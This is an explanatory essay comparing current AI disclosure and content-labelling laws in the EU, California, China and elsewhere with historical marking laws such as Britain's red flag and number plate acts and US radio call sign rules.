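# Laws that made new technologies identify themselves, and what they teach about AI disclosure

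## What marking laws are and what today's AI rules require

A marking law requires a technology, a product or a message to identify itself. Governments have written such laws for road engines, cars, radio stations, packaged food and junk email. The newest ones cover artificial intelligence (AI). They require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and companies to mark the images, sound and text that their AI generators produce. Most of the AI rules are too new to have much of a record. The older laws have a mixed record. Number plates still work after more than a century, but other marks fell out of use or were never widely adopted.

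Marks do three different jobs, and some marks do two of them. A warning mark shows people nearby that a certain kind of machine is present. Examples are the orange triangle on the back of a slow tractor and the red flag that British law once required someone to carry ahead of a steam engine on the road. The computer scientist Toby Walsh named a proposed "Turing Red Flag" law for AI after that flag. An identity mark leads to a responsible person, usually through a register. A car's number plate reveals almost nothing about the car, but the police can use it to find the registered keeper. A description label shows what a thing is, what it contains or where it comes from, like the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits.

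To compare a number plate with a watermark one has to put the same questions to both. Five of them do most of the work:

- Who must mark? The duty can fall on the maker, the seller, the owner or the user. Makers are usually few and easy to find, and users are not.
- Who reads the mark? It may be a pedestrian, a police officer, a shopper or a piece of software.
- Can an inspector detect an omission? A car without a plate is visibly a car without a plate. An unlabelled AI essay looks like any other essay, so the missing label means nothing to an inspector who does not already know where the text came from.
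- What does a violator lose? It may be a fine, a licence, access to a market or nothing at all.
- What ended the rule, or preserved it? Legislatures repeal marks, courts strike them down and technology overtakes them. Some survive because an authority has a control point, such as a factory, port or licensing office, where it can check many marks at once.

It is too early to know what will end or preserve the AI rules, but the legal texts are fairly specific about who must mark, who reads the mark and what a violator loses.

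### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering AI in general, divides marking duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers outside the EU are also bound if people use their systems' output inside it. The duties don't cover personal, non-professional use. This leaves a large gap, because someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it unless the activity regularly earns them money.

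Providers are responsible for bot disclosure, which means telling a person that they are dealing with an automated system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn it is AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless members of the public use them to report one. The Commission wants the obviousness exception read narrowly, but it limits the duty to genuine two-way exchange. The duty therefore does not cover tools that only collect data or send automated responses, or AI that works in the background.

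Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. They can use a watermark, which is a signal inside the content, or a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that states how it was made. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The standard therefore changes with the technology, and providers can dispute what it requires at any given time. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt, and there is another exception for criminal investigation. The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, also exclude source code, short strings of characters, output that passes only between machines,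 and intermediate material in closed industrial settings such as film production.

The remaining duties fall on deployers. Deployers who use emotion recognition, or systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data, must tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating. They do not have to say what it is for. The duty applies whether the system runs live or on recordings, again with an exception for criminal investigation.

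Deployers must also label deepfakes, which the act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely only on the hidden mark the provider embedded. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Law enforcement is exempt here too.

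Text has a rule of its own. A deployer must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but not if a human has reviewed it, or an editor has controlled it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publication. Spell-checking does not count as review. A newspaper that edits AI drafts as seriously as it edits its reporters' copy therefore owes its readers no label, and this exception may turn out to cover much of what the professional press publishes. (There is a law-enforcement exception for text as well.)

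All of this information must reach people clearly, no later than their first interaction or exposure. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to meet the duties on marking and labelling content. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. Under the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, fines for breaching Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement.

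Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but some providers had until 2 December to comply with one of its duties, machine-readable marking. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, gave this extension to providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August. The EU's Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July. A generator launched on or after 2 August had to mark its output from the start. Chatbot disclosure, deepfake labels, text labels and notices of emotion recognition had no grace period. People may read the extension too broadly partly because the same regulation also sets 2 December as the start of new bans, unrelated to marking, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

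The grace period has ended. Deployers do not have to label content from before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages them to.

### California

California's first AI marking law is older and much narrower. The governor signed it in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. *Bots* (LegiScan, 2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are not, or not substantially, the work of a person. Using one is unlawful only if the user communicates with someone in California online, intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. The law would therefore seem not to cover a bot that passes for human but describes its product truthfully. Anyone who discloses clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot is not liable.

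The law places no duty on the platforms where bots operate, specifies no penalty, and gives individuals no right to sue under it. However, Mondaq's *California’s new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* notes that regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's general unfair competition law. A bill to strengthen the bot law stalled in committee in August 2025.

The legislature has since added disclosure duties for particular kinds of chatbot, without the test of intent. A 2025 law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which the law firm O'Melveny describes as systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs. Their operators must tell users that the companion is artificial where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Another statute, *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), covers customer service. It requires businesses with more than $500 million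 in annual revenue to disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot and to offer a route to a human, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, but it cannot take effect before 1 January 2027 because it is not an urgency measure.

A separate statute, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, governs marks on content. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but *AB 853* (GovBuddy, 2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The headline of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the date one day early. The legislature then rewrote the act in SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, so any summary written before that date is now wrong on several points.

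The original act bound only companies whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users. According to the text that CalMatters (2026) carries, it now binds anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. To the extent technically feasible, they must put a hidden ("latent") disclosure in every image, video or audio file that the system creates or alters by more than a minor modification such as cropping. The disclosure has to give:

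- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and the provider must offer a free tool that anyone can use to check a file for it. The law does not cover text or products that consist only of video games without user-made content. Until 2029, it also exempts systems that serve mainly as assistive technology for disabled people. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

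The rewrite also dropped the requirement that providers offer users the option of a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports. The bill's findings suggest a reason: conflicts between the visible and hidden information about a file's origin damage trust in that origin and in the authenticity of any person or institution that appears in the content. A Californian looking at an AI-generated picture today therefore has no right under this act to see any sign that AI made it. To find out, they have to suspect the picture first and then run it through a tool.

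Platforms are supposed to close that gap. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show users that it exists. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip it out. From the same day, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the hidden disclosure. From 1 January 2028, camera and phone makers must ensure that new devices embed a mark in genuine recordings by default. A further law, mentioned in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), prohibits deleting digital watermarks.

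The chairs of the working group that drafted the EU's marking rules have described them as aligned with California's, which is broadly fair for hidden marks on images, sound and video. Unlike California's act, the EU rules also cover text and require professional users to put a visible or audible label on deepfakes.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public, such as synthetic voices, faces and human-like text. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata containing the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number.

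The Chinese rules differ from others in how much they require of platforms, which must check uploads and sort them. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the platform says that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Users who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, but only after accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

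### Other rules now in force

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated output. India's amended information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels and embedded identifiers on synthetic audio and visual content, and require large social media platforms to collect declarations from users who upload it. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Utah's law of May 2024, which the state narrowed a year later, requires businesses to disclose generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked in high-risk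 exchanges. Since 24 September 2025, Maine has barred businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they give clear notice.

### Which type of mark each duty creates

| Duty | Who must mark | Who reads the mark | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: chatbot disclosure | Provider | Person in the conversation | Warning mark |
| EU: machine-readable mark | Provider | Software | Description label |
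| EU: notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Person exposed | Warning mark |
| EU: label on deepfakes and public-interest text | Deployer | Viewer or reader | Description label |
| California: 2019 bot law | User of the bot | Person it contacts | Warning mark |
| California: companion and customer-service chatbots | Operator or business | User or customer | Warning mark |
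| California: hidden disclosure | Provider | Software | Description label; identity mark for the provider |
| California: camera mark, from 2028 | Device maker | Software | Description label |
| China: visible label | Provider, platform or user | Viewer or reader | Description label |
| China: hidden label | Provider | Platform software | Description label; identity mark for the provider |
| South Korea: advance notice | Business | User | Warning mark |
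| South Korea: output label | Business | Viewer, reader or software | Description label |
| India: label and identifier | Service that generates content | Viewer and software | Description label |
| New York, Utah and Maine: chatbot disclosure | Operator, business or professional | User or customer | Warning mark |

Some of these placements are debatable. A chatbot's disclosure, like the red flag, is meant to alert people to a machine in front of them while they can still act on the knowledge, but one could also call it a description label because it describes the chatbot. The camera mark is unusual in another way, because it labels genuine content and leaves synthetic content unmarked.

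Omissions are also easier to detect when the duty to mark falls on the provider rather than the deployer. An inspector can generate an image with the provider's product and check it for the mark, knowing that the image is synthetic. To enforce a deployer's duty, the inspector has to prove that an unlabelled video already in circulation is AI-generated before the missing label counts as an offence. Under California's 2019 law, the inspector likewise has to prove that an account is a bot.

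No mark in the table identifies the person who used the AI. The hidden labels required in California and China name the company behind the generator and give each item a number, much like a manufacturer's badge and serial number on a car with no number plate. Neither set of rules creates a public register for looking up who typed the prompt. California also bars its verification tool from revealing personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed.

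## Statutes and court reports on the red flag and the number plate

The red flag requirement is the most famous marking law, but people often get its dates wrong. In the 1860s, British law required two marks for road engines, first an identity mark, which was the forerunner of the number plate, and then a warning mark, the red flag. The flag requirement was national law in England for 13 years.

The UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* required every locomotive on a public road to display its weight and its owner's name, "conspicuously and legibly affixed". These locomotives were usually steam engines that hauled loads or drove farm machinery. An owner who left the marks off risked a fine of up to £5, and one who fraudulently displayed a false weight risked £10. The act did not set up a register of owners' names. A register was presumably unnecessary while engines were few and their owners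 well known in the district.

The Locomotives Act 1865, quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, introduced the red flag. It required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with the flag "constantly displayed", warn riders, signal the driver to stop when necessary and help horses past. The act also limited speed to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and engines now had to display the owner's address as well as the name.

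Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that Members of Parliament (MPs) spoke of fatal accidents and of engines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. MPs agreed that somebody should walk in front of the engine but disagreed about how far ahead. Some wanted a minimum of 60 or 100 yards, others wanted the same figures as a maximum, and one proposal left the distance to the crew.

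### The Watford prosecution

Court reports show whether owners actually did what the statutes required. The Hertford Mercury & Reformer's *Waving (or not) of a red flag* gives an unusually detailed account of a case that magistrates heard at Watford on 20 June 1876.

At about eight in the morning on 10 June, Inspector Chapman saw a locomotive near the market place with nobody in front of it. Further on, he found a man walking 125 to 130 yards ahead with something rolled up under his arm. Many people were in the street. Chapman climbed on to the engine and asked the driver his name, while the man in front walked on as far as the Colne bridge without unfurling what he was carrying.

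A constable swore that the flagman had kept his hands in his pockets the whole time, and a coal dealer said that the flag was not displayed. The driver insisted that it was. The stoker agreed that the flagman's hands were in his pockets, but said that he carried a bright red flag over his arm, sticking out sideways with perhaps two folds unrolled. The flagman and a labourer gave much the same account.

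The magistrates decided that even by this account nobody had displayed the flag as the act required. They fined the defendant, Mr Sladen of Bushey, £2 10s and ordered him to pay £2 7s 6d in costs.

Sladen's crew had complied with the expensive part of the rule by keeping a man in front, at twice the required distance. The court punished the failure to unroll his flag, which a coal dealer could see as well as a policeman. The witnesses argued about how much of the flag was showing, but nobody had to prove that the vehicle behind it was a locomotive. Under the AI rules that bind deployers, the equivalent step of proving that AI was used is the hard one.

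The engine also carried an identity mark. After describing how Chapman questioned the driver, the newspaper adds, "His name was also on the engine." "His" could mean the driver's, but it more likely means the owner's, because the law required the owner's name and the newspaper calls the engine Sladen's. If so, the inspector had a name for the summons without needing the crew to give him one.

A single conviction can't show how many other flagmen walked with the flag rolled up. The chairman made a point of saying that the inspector was right to bring the case, which may mean somebody had thought it petty.

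### How and when the flag ended

Two years later Parliament abolished the flag in England. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister in charge of the bill told the House of Commons on 9 July 1878 that they all agreed on getting rid of it, because it "did more harm than good". The complaint was that the flag frightened horses. Colonel Beaumont, who wanted fewer restrictions on road engines, described the flagman's duty as "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards", and Sir Julian Goldsmid agreed. Neither gave figures, so the number of horses that bolted at the flag is unknown. Still, this was an objection to the mark itself, separate from its expense.

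The House had a similar argument about lamps on the same day. Another member, Mr Gregory, wanted engines to carry a red light at the front and another light at the rear at night. Beaumont answered that with the glare of their fires as well they would become so formidable that they might be driven off the road, and the House rejected the idea. (Heavy engines did eventually have to carry a red rear light, as Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* sets out.)

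The walking man caused more disagreement than the flag. At this stage, the bill moved him from ahead of the engine to its side. Gregory feared that a carriage would then meet an oncoming engine at a bend in a narrow road. Beresford Hope thought the "red rag" was not essential but wanted the man ahead, where he could prevent trouble. Their side lost the vote by 185 to 76, but the final law, section 29 of the UK Parliament's *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878*, kept a man on foot at least 20 yards ahead, to help horses where necessary, and left out the flag.

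Section 29 applied only to England, which in the statutes of the time included Wales. Scotland had its own amending act in 1878, which the official notes to the *Locomotive Act 1861* list. Scottish law still required a man to accompany heavy engines on foot in April 1906, when an MP blamed the rule for several deaths (Hansard, 1906). He said that men who could not walk the whole of a long journey rode on the engine's draw bars and were killed. The minister replied that an act of 1898 had already freed the attendants of heavy engines in England and Wales from having to walk. Neither man mentioned a flag, which suggests, but does not prove, that Scotland had dropped the flag requirement too.

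Some English counties also kept the flag requirement through byelaws. West Sussex called for a man with a flag behind the engine as well as one in front. Historians regard these byelaws as exceeding the counties' powers, although the 1878 act let counties make rules "for regulating the use of locomotives upon any highway", which a county could interpret broadly.

The common claim that the flag lasted until 1896 is wrong about English national law, though it may be true of a few counties. Walsh (2015) makes it in *Turing's Red Flag*, and so does Lindsey. Hansard records that in May 1895 an MP asked about the man "carrying a red flag", and the minister, George Shaw-Lefevre, did not correct him. It also records that in June 1896 the next minister, Henry Chaplin, told the Commons that a man still had to walk 20 yards ahead "waving a red flag in his hand", which combined the distance from the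 1878 act with the flag from the 1865 one. Parliamentary debates are good evidence of what politicians believed, but establishing what the law required means reading the acts.

Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects the mistake and describes a prosecution that fits the correction. On 20 January 1896 a constable in Kent saw a Benz car pass his cottage at what he judged to be 8 mph. He caught up with it half an hour later and asked the driver, Mr Arnold, whether his name was on the car. It was not. The constable also told him that three people should have been in charge of the car, one of them walking in front, but did not mention a flag. The court fined Arnold on four summonses, and he paid more than £4 including costs.

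The main changes to the two marks were these:

| Act | Vehicles | Warning | Identity mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | All road locomotives | Lamps at night | Owner's name |
| 1865 | All road locomotives | Walker 60 yards ahead with a red flag; lamps at night | Owner's name and address |
| 1878 (England and Wales) | All road locomotives | Walker 20 yards ahead, no flag; lamps at night | No change |
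| 1896 | Light vehicles | Bell or similar device; lamp at night | None |
| 1898 (England and Wales) | Heavy engines | Attendant, who need not walk; lamps at night | Licence or registration plate |
| 1903 | Motor cars | As in 1896 | Registered number |

### From the owner's name to the number plate

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted light vehicles from the earlier acts. To qualify, a vehicle had to weigh less than three tons unladen, draw no more than one other vehicle and emit no smoke or visible vapour except by accident or for a short time. These vehicles no longer needed a man on foot, but they had to carry a bell or another instrument that could give "audible and sufficient warning". The speed limit rose to 14 mph, but regulations soon cut it to 12.

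The exemption also released light cars from the duty to show the owner's name, so for about seven years the law required no identity mark on a car that could do 12 mph. From 1898, slower heavy engines on the same roads had to carry a plate.

Car use grew quickly after 1896, and *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) describes calls from the motor industry and the public for further changes to the law. Many police chiefs wanted numbers on cars. Most motorists hated the idea, and Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates* collects their objections. In 1900 the magazine compared a number to "the mark of Cain". A year later the Automobile Club sent county councils a manifesto, signed by 99% of its members, warning that the stigma "would prevent gentlemen from purchasing motor vehicles". One reader did not want a placard fit for a cab on his private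 carriage. Another, Leopold Canning, said that motorists who supported numbering were "sealing the doom of the industry".

A few objections were more practical. One correspondent expected practical jokers and nervous old ladies to report his number without cause. Another suggested numbering only the cars of known bad drivers, as a punishment. The police chiefs were unmoved, with one pointing out that constables wore numbers and another that steam launches carried them.

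The Automobile Club dropped its opposition to number plates in return for a higher speed limit. By 1902 MPs had concluded that the existing motoring law was "absolutely ineffective", and the club told its members that they could either accept identification or keep the 12 mph limit. Number plates would help the police catch the offenders who were giving all drivers a bad name, which weakened the case for restricting everyone's speed because of the worst drivers. The law of 1903 raised the limit to 20 mph.

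The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* (1903) gave the identity mark what the painted name had lacked, which was a register. Owners had to register each car with a county or borough council for £1, or five shillings for a motorcycle. The council assigned a number, and the car had to show it along with a mark for the council. Other provisions closed the obvious ways out:

- Driving without the mark was an offence, and so was letting it become hard to read, unless the driver had taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep it clear.
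- Forging a mark, altering one fraudulently or lending one fraudulently to somebody else was also an offence.
- If a driver gave no name or a false one after driving dangerously, the owner had to tell the police what he knew about who it was.
- A constable who saw someone driving dangerously could arrest the driver without a warrant if the car had no mark.

The arrest power is the cleverest of these because a driver who removed the plate to avoid identification gave the police a reason to detain him on the spot. In a case of dangerous driving, leaving off the plate could therefore be worse for him than showing it. No AI rule now in force has quite the same effect.

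Registration began on 1 January 1904. The act was temporary and due to lapse at the end of 1906, so Parliament could have dropped the plate by doing nothing, but it extended the act after a Royal Commission on Motor Cars reported. Walsh gives a figure of 1,715,421 vehicles on British roads in 1926, so the motorists were badly wrong about their own market when they confidently predicted the industry's doom. The figure does not show that numbering helped sales, because the same act raised the speed limit and cars kept improving.

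### What writers on AI take from the flag

Walsh concedes that the 1865 act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. Walsh defends only the idea behind it, that people had a right to advance warning until society had adjusted to the new machines. Under the law Walsh proposes for AI, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. Society might repeal the law once such systems became normal.

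The 1878 debate gives this some support. Beaumont told the House that where engines ran regularly along country roads, people by the roadside "hardly took the trouble to look". That is the adjustment Walsh has in mind, and it had taken about 13 years. But Beaumont was arguing for removing the third man. MPs dropped the flag because they thought it frightened horses, which it would have done from its first day on the road. Walsh's essay contains little about warnings that are themselves harmful.

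Lindsey draws the opposite lesson, that regulators who clamp down too hard and too early may do more damage than the technology would have done. The article is about S.B. 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of very large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess risks and be able to shut a model down, so it was mainly a safety measure and has little in common with a duty to display a mark. Lindsey therefore treats the flag as one part of a package with the speed limits and the crew rules. Lindsey objects that Parliament wrote the package for steam engines of up to 14 tons and then left it to govern one-ton cars, and this objection to the package seems right.

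Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, reaches a similar view using the examples of printing presses, comic books and elevators. Dickinson argues that legislators react to each new technology with detailed rules that soon look foolish, when the general law of negligence, fraud and contract could have covered the same problems. For example, Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over 2 mph. Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change for a new technology, but asks that the changes be "rare, modest, and general".

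The number plate is a difficult case for Dickinson's argument. General law already made careless drivers liable for the harm they did, but a person hit by a car can't sue a driver he can't identify, and cars made it much easier to leave the scene. The plate was a rule for one technology, and many drivers loathed it, but its main effect was to make the general law usable against them. Dickinson's argument is stronger against rules that add little to existing law. California's 2019 bot law may be one such rule, since it applies only where somebody intends to deceive.

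### Whether the flag held back British motoring

Lindsey reports the view, common at the time and since, that the Red Flag Acts made Britain lose an early lead in motoring to France, Germany and the United States. In a footnote, Lindsey declines to prove this and says that for the article's purposes it is enough that people have long believed it. That is reasonable, but the flag is evidence against marking laws only if the Acts did cause the loss and the flag requirement in particular was responsible.

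England dropped the red flag requirement from national law in 1878. By Lindsey's own account, Benz and Daimler introduced the petrol engine to the public between 1882 and 1886. So national law never required a petrol car in England to follow a red flag, although a county byelaw might conceivably have done so.

The flag could still have slowed the development of steam vehicles between 1865 and 1878, but it is hard to see how it did so by itself. The burdens were paying a third man and going no faster than he could walk, and both remained after he stopped carrying the flag. Beaumont complained in 1878 that the man was "simply useless" and an unnecessary cost, but failed to get rid of him.

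There is much better evidence against the other rules. In June 1895 Shaw-Lefevre told the Commons that they "practically prohibited" the light carriages then running in Paris. The rules he listed, as recorded in Hansard, were the crew of three with one walking in front, the speed limits, and a £10 licence for every county in which the vehicle ran. He did not list the flag. One opponent of the 1896 bill put the price of a car at £250, so each county licence would have cost 4% of that. Chaplin said in the same debate that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the chief patents. Both ministers were promoting bills to relax the law and had good reason to make it look as bad as possible.

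Police enforced the speed limits at least some of the time. In April 1895 a Doncaster court fined the driver of a traction engine ten shillings for doing 3½ mph in a 2 mph zone, according to the Mexborough and Swinton Times' *Breach of the Locomotive Act*. He had pleaded that it was a bank holiday and he was doing his best to get out of town. Others got away with driving much faster. That August, Hansard records, an MP told the Commons that a petroleum car belonging to Evelyn Ellis had carried four people 56 miles from Micheldever to Datchet in five and a half hours. Its average speed was about 10 mph, two and a half times the limit on country roads. A rich enthusiast could evidently ignore the acts for a day, but a manufacturer would probably have struggled to sell many cars to people who could not legally drive them above walking pace.

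The man in front held cars back until 1896 because he was on foot. A critic of marking laws could fairly reply that he was also a warning, even without his flag, and this is probably the best version of the usual lesson. But the bell that replaced him also warned people, and a car could carry it at any speed. The notices that bot disclosure laws require are much closer to the bell, since a chatbot can give one without slowing down.

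### Sounds on electric cars and lamps on automated cars

Electric cars now carry a version of that bell. At low speed an electric motor is so quiet that a pedestrian, especially a blind one, may not notice the car coming. At higher speeds the tyres make enough noise. EU law has therefore required every new electric and hybrid car since July 2021 to emit an artificial sound at speeds up to about 20 km/h. A similar US rule, made under a 2010 act of Congress, has applied in full since March 2021 and covers speeds up to 30 km/h. Both rules put the duty on the manufacturer, so the driver does not have to remember anything.

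The injury data support the case for a warning sound. Phil Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied collisions in Great Britain from 2013 to 2017. Electric and hybrid cars injured or killed about 5.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles, against 2.4 for petrol and diesel cars. The difference appeared in towns but not in the countryside, as one would expect if quietness at low speed were the cause, though it could also reflect who drives hybrids in towns and how they drive. All of these collisions happened before the EU requirement began, so they cannot show whether the added sound prevents collisions.

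Walsh suggested in 2015 that self-driving cars carry distinctive plates, like those of learner drivers, or a flashing magenta light. Other motorists could then expect different behaviour from them, such as stopping reliably when a traffic light changes. Walsh also noted that if automated cars become the better drivers, it may make more sense to label human drivers instead.

The industry has since settled on turquoise, a colour that other vehicle lamps do not use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had given it permission to fit turquoise lamps that light up while its automated system is driving. The lamps are partly meant to show police why the person behind the wheel is not watching the road. The permissions applied only to Mercedes-Benz, and neither required other manufacturers to fit the lamps. The lamps' effect on injuries will be difficult to measure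 even when many cars have them, because they light up only when the computer is driving, so any change in the number of crashes could be due to either the lamps or the automated driving.

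## Enforcement records on radio call signs

The court report from Watford covers one engine on one morning. Regulators keep broader records of the violators they cited, the fines they imposed and the money they collected. American radio is a useful case because one kind of rule applied to two very different groups, broadcasters and users of Citizens Band (CB) radio, a short-distance service for the general public. Each station had to announce its call sign, a short string of letters, or letters and digits, that the government assigned to it. A call sign works like a number plate, except that an operator has to speak or send it every time. Broadcasters have long done so, but many CB users did not, and the government eventually stopped requiring them to.

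### How call signs became compulsory

Early American radio operators chose their own call signs. The radio historian Thomas White writes in *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)* that the United States was slow to regulate radio compared with most other countries. An act of 1910 required larger ships to carry radio equipment, but stations did not need a licence until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, a few months after the Titanic sank.

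The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) required each licence to state the station's owner, its location and "other particulars for its identification". It mentioned call letters only for government stations, whose letters had to appear in a published list. Private stations soon had official call letters too, and in May 1913 the government issued a booklet about them. Anyone who operated without a licence risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. The owner of a licensed station that broke the technical regulations owed a $100 penalty, and the government could revoke the licence for repeated violations.

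Enforcement could be gentle. Around 1916 W. T. Scofield, a professional telegrapher in Stamford, Connecticut, went on the air with a call sign he had made up. The local inspector warned him and gave him a temporary licence on the spot. Scofield kept transmitting without applying for a permanent one. A federal jury convicted him, and he was fined $5 plus costs.

The act failed when broadcasting boomed. In the spring of 1926 a federal court ruled that the government could not hold a station to the frequency and hours in its licence, and White dates the "near-chaos" in broadcasting from that summer. Officials could identify the stations that moved to better frequencies by their call signs, but had little power over them. The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse a licence to a station that did not serve the public interest. The Federal Communications Commission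 (FCC) took over its work in 1934.

Under section 73.1201 of the FCC's current regulations, a broadcaster must identify itself at the beginning and end of each period of operation, and also every hour, at a natural break in the programme as close to the hour as possible. The announcement consists of the call letters followed immediately by the community named in the licence. A television station may show these on screen instead of announcing them aloud.

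### Why broadcasters identify themselves

A broadcaster could hardly hide by omitting its call sign, because it transmits for hours a day on a known frequency from a fixed tower, and the FCC has its address. It also has a lot to lose, since it can't do business without a licence. Most stations want listeners to remember their names anyway, and announcing the call sign helps advertise them.

The best evidence of broadcasters' good behaviour is indirect. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FCC's enforcement of the radio rules. Its 1972 report, *Fundamental Changes Needed To Achieve Effective Enforcement Of Radio Communication Regulations*, recommended far fewer on-site inspections of AM broadcast stations and listed these inspections among the activities that contributed little to solving current enforcement problems. The inspections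 covered much more than station identification, so this is not a compliance rate for call signs. Still, GAO thought the FCC's overall enforcement was ineffective, and it evidently did not think broadcasters were the problem.

CB was a large part of the trouble. In March 1971, the FCC's field engineers reported that violations on CB were "rampant" and the situation completely chaotic. They warned that disregard for the rules was spreading to other radio services.

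The FCC had built its monitoring network to pick up faint, distant signals, so its 19 fixed listening stations stood away from cities. By 1972 about 90% of American radio stations were outside the listening stations' effective range, because most new stations were short-range sets in and around towns. Engineers in vehicles could hear these sets and detected 5.2 violations per day of work, compared with 0.6 for staff at the fixed stations. Yet the FCC put 94% of its monitoring effort into the fixed stations.

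### The missing call signs on Citizens Band

The FCC opened the popular form of CB radio in 1958 for business, necessary personal and some emergency messages. Applicants did not have to show that they needed it. According to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), the number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, and they covered almost six million transmitters. An examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application.

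CB operators had to give their call signs at the beginning and end of each transmission. Many used nicknames instead, such as Silver Fox, Bootlegger or Mule Skinner. In fiscal year 1974 the FCC cited about 9,600 violations of the CB rules, and 2,398 of them, or 25%, were for failing to identify the station. The next most common violations were using channels wrongly (1,247) and talking for too long (1,054).

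Some operators had a good reason to stay anonymous. The rules had banned idle conversation on CB since 1965, so anyone who used a call sign before chatting was giving evidence against himself. Truck drivers used CB to warn each other about police radar and open weighing stations. Of the 45 states that answered GAO's questions, 42 reported that people were using CB to break the law or avoid its enforcement.

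Anyone listening could hear that Mule Skinner had not given a call sign, but that did not tell the engineer who or where Mule Skinner was. The FCC often detected violations that it could not cite because it could not identify the station. Leaving out the call sign on CB hid the operator, whereas a constable who noticed a car without a number plate at least had the car in front of him.

To find violators, FCC engineers drove around with direction-finding equipment and tape recorders. They spent several evenings in a city, and on the operations that the auditors watched, locating one violator took up to an hour. The FCC's studies had called for 13 such teams to cover the country, but the agency had money for only four. The work could be dangerous. When an FCC representative told an operator in Columbus, Ohio, that his station was breaking the rules, the operator hit the representative and threatened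 to use a gun. The city attorney declined to prosecute.

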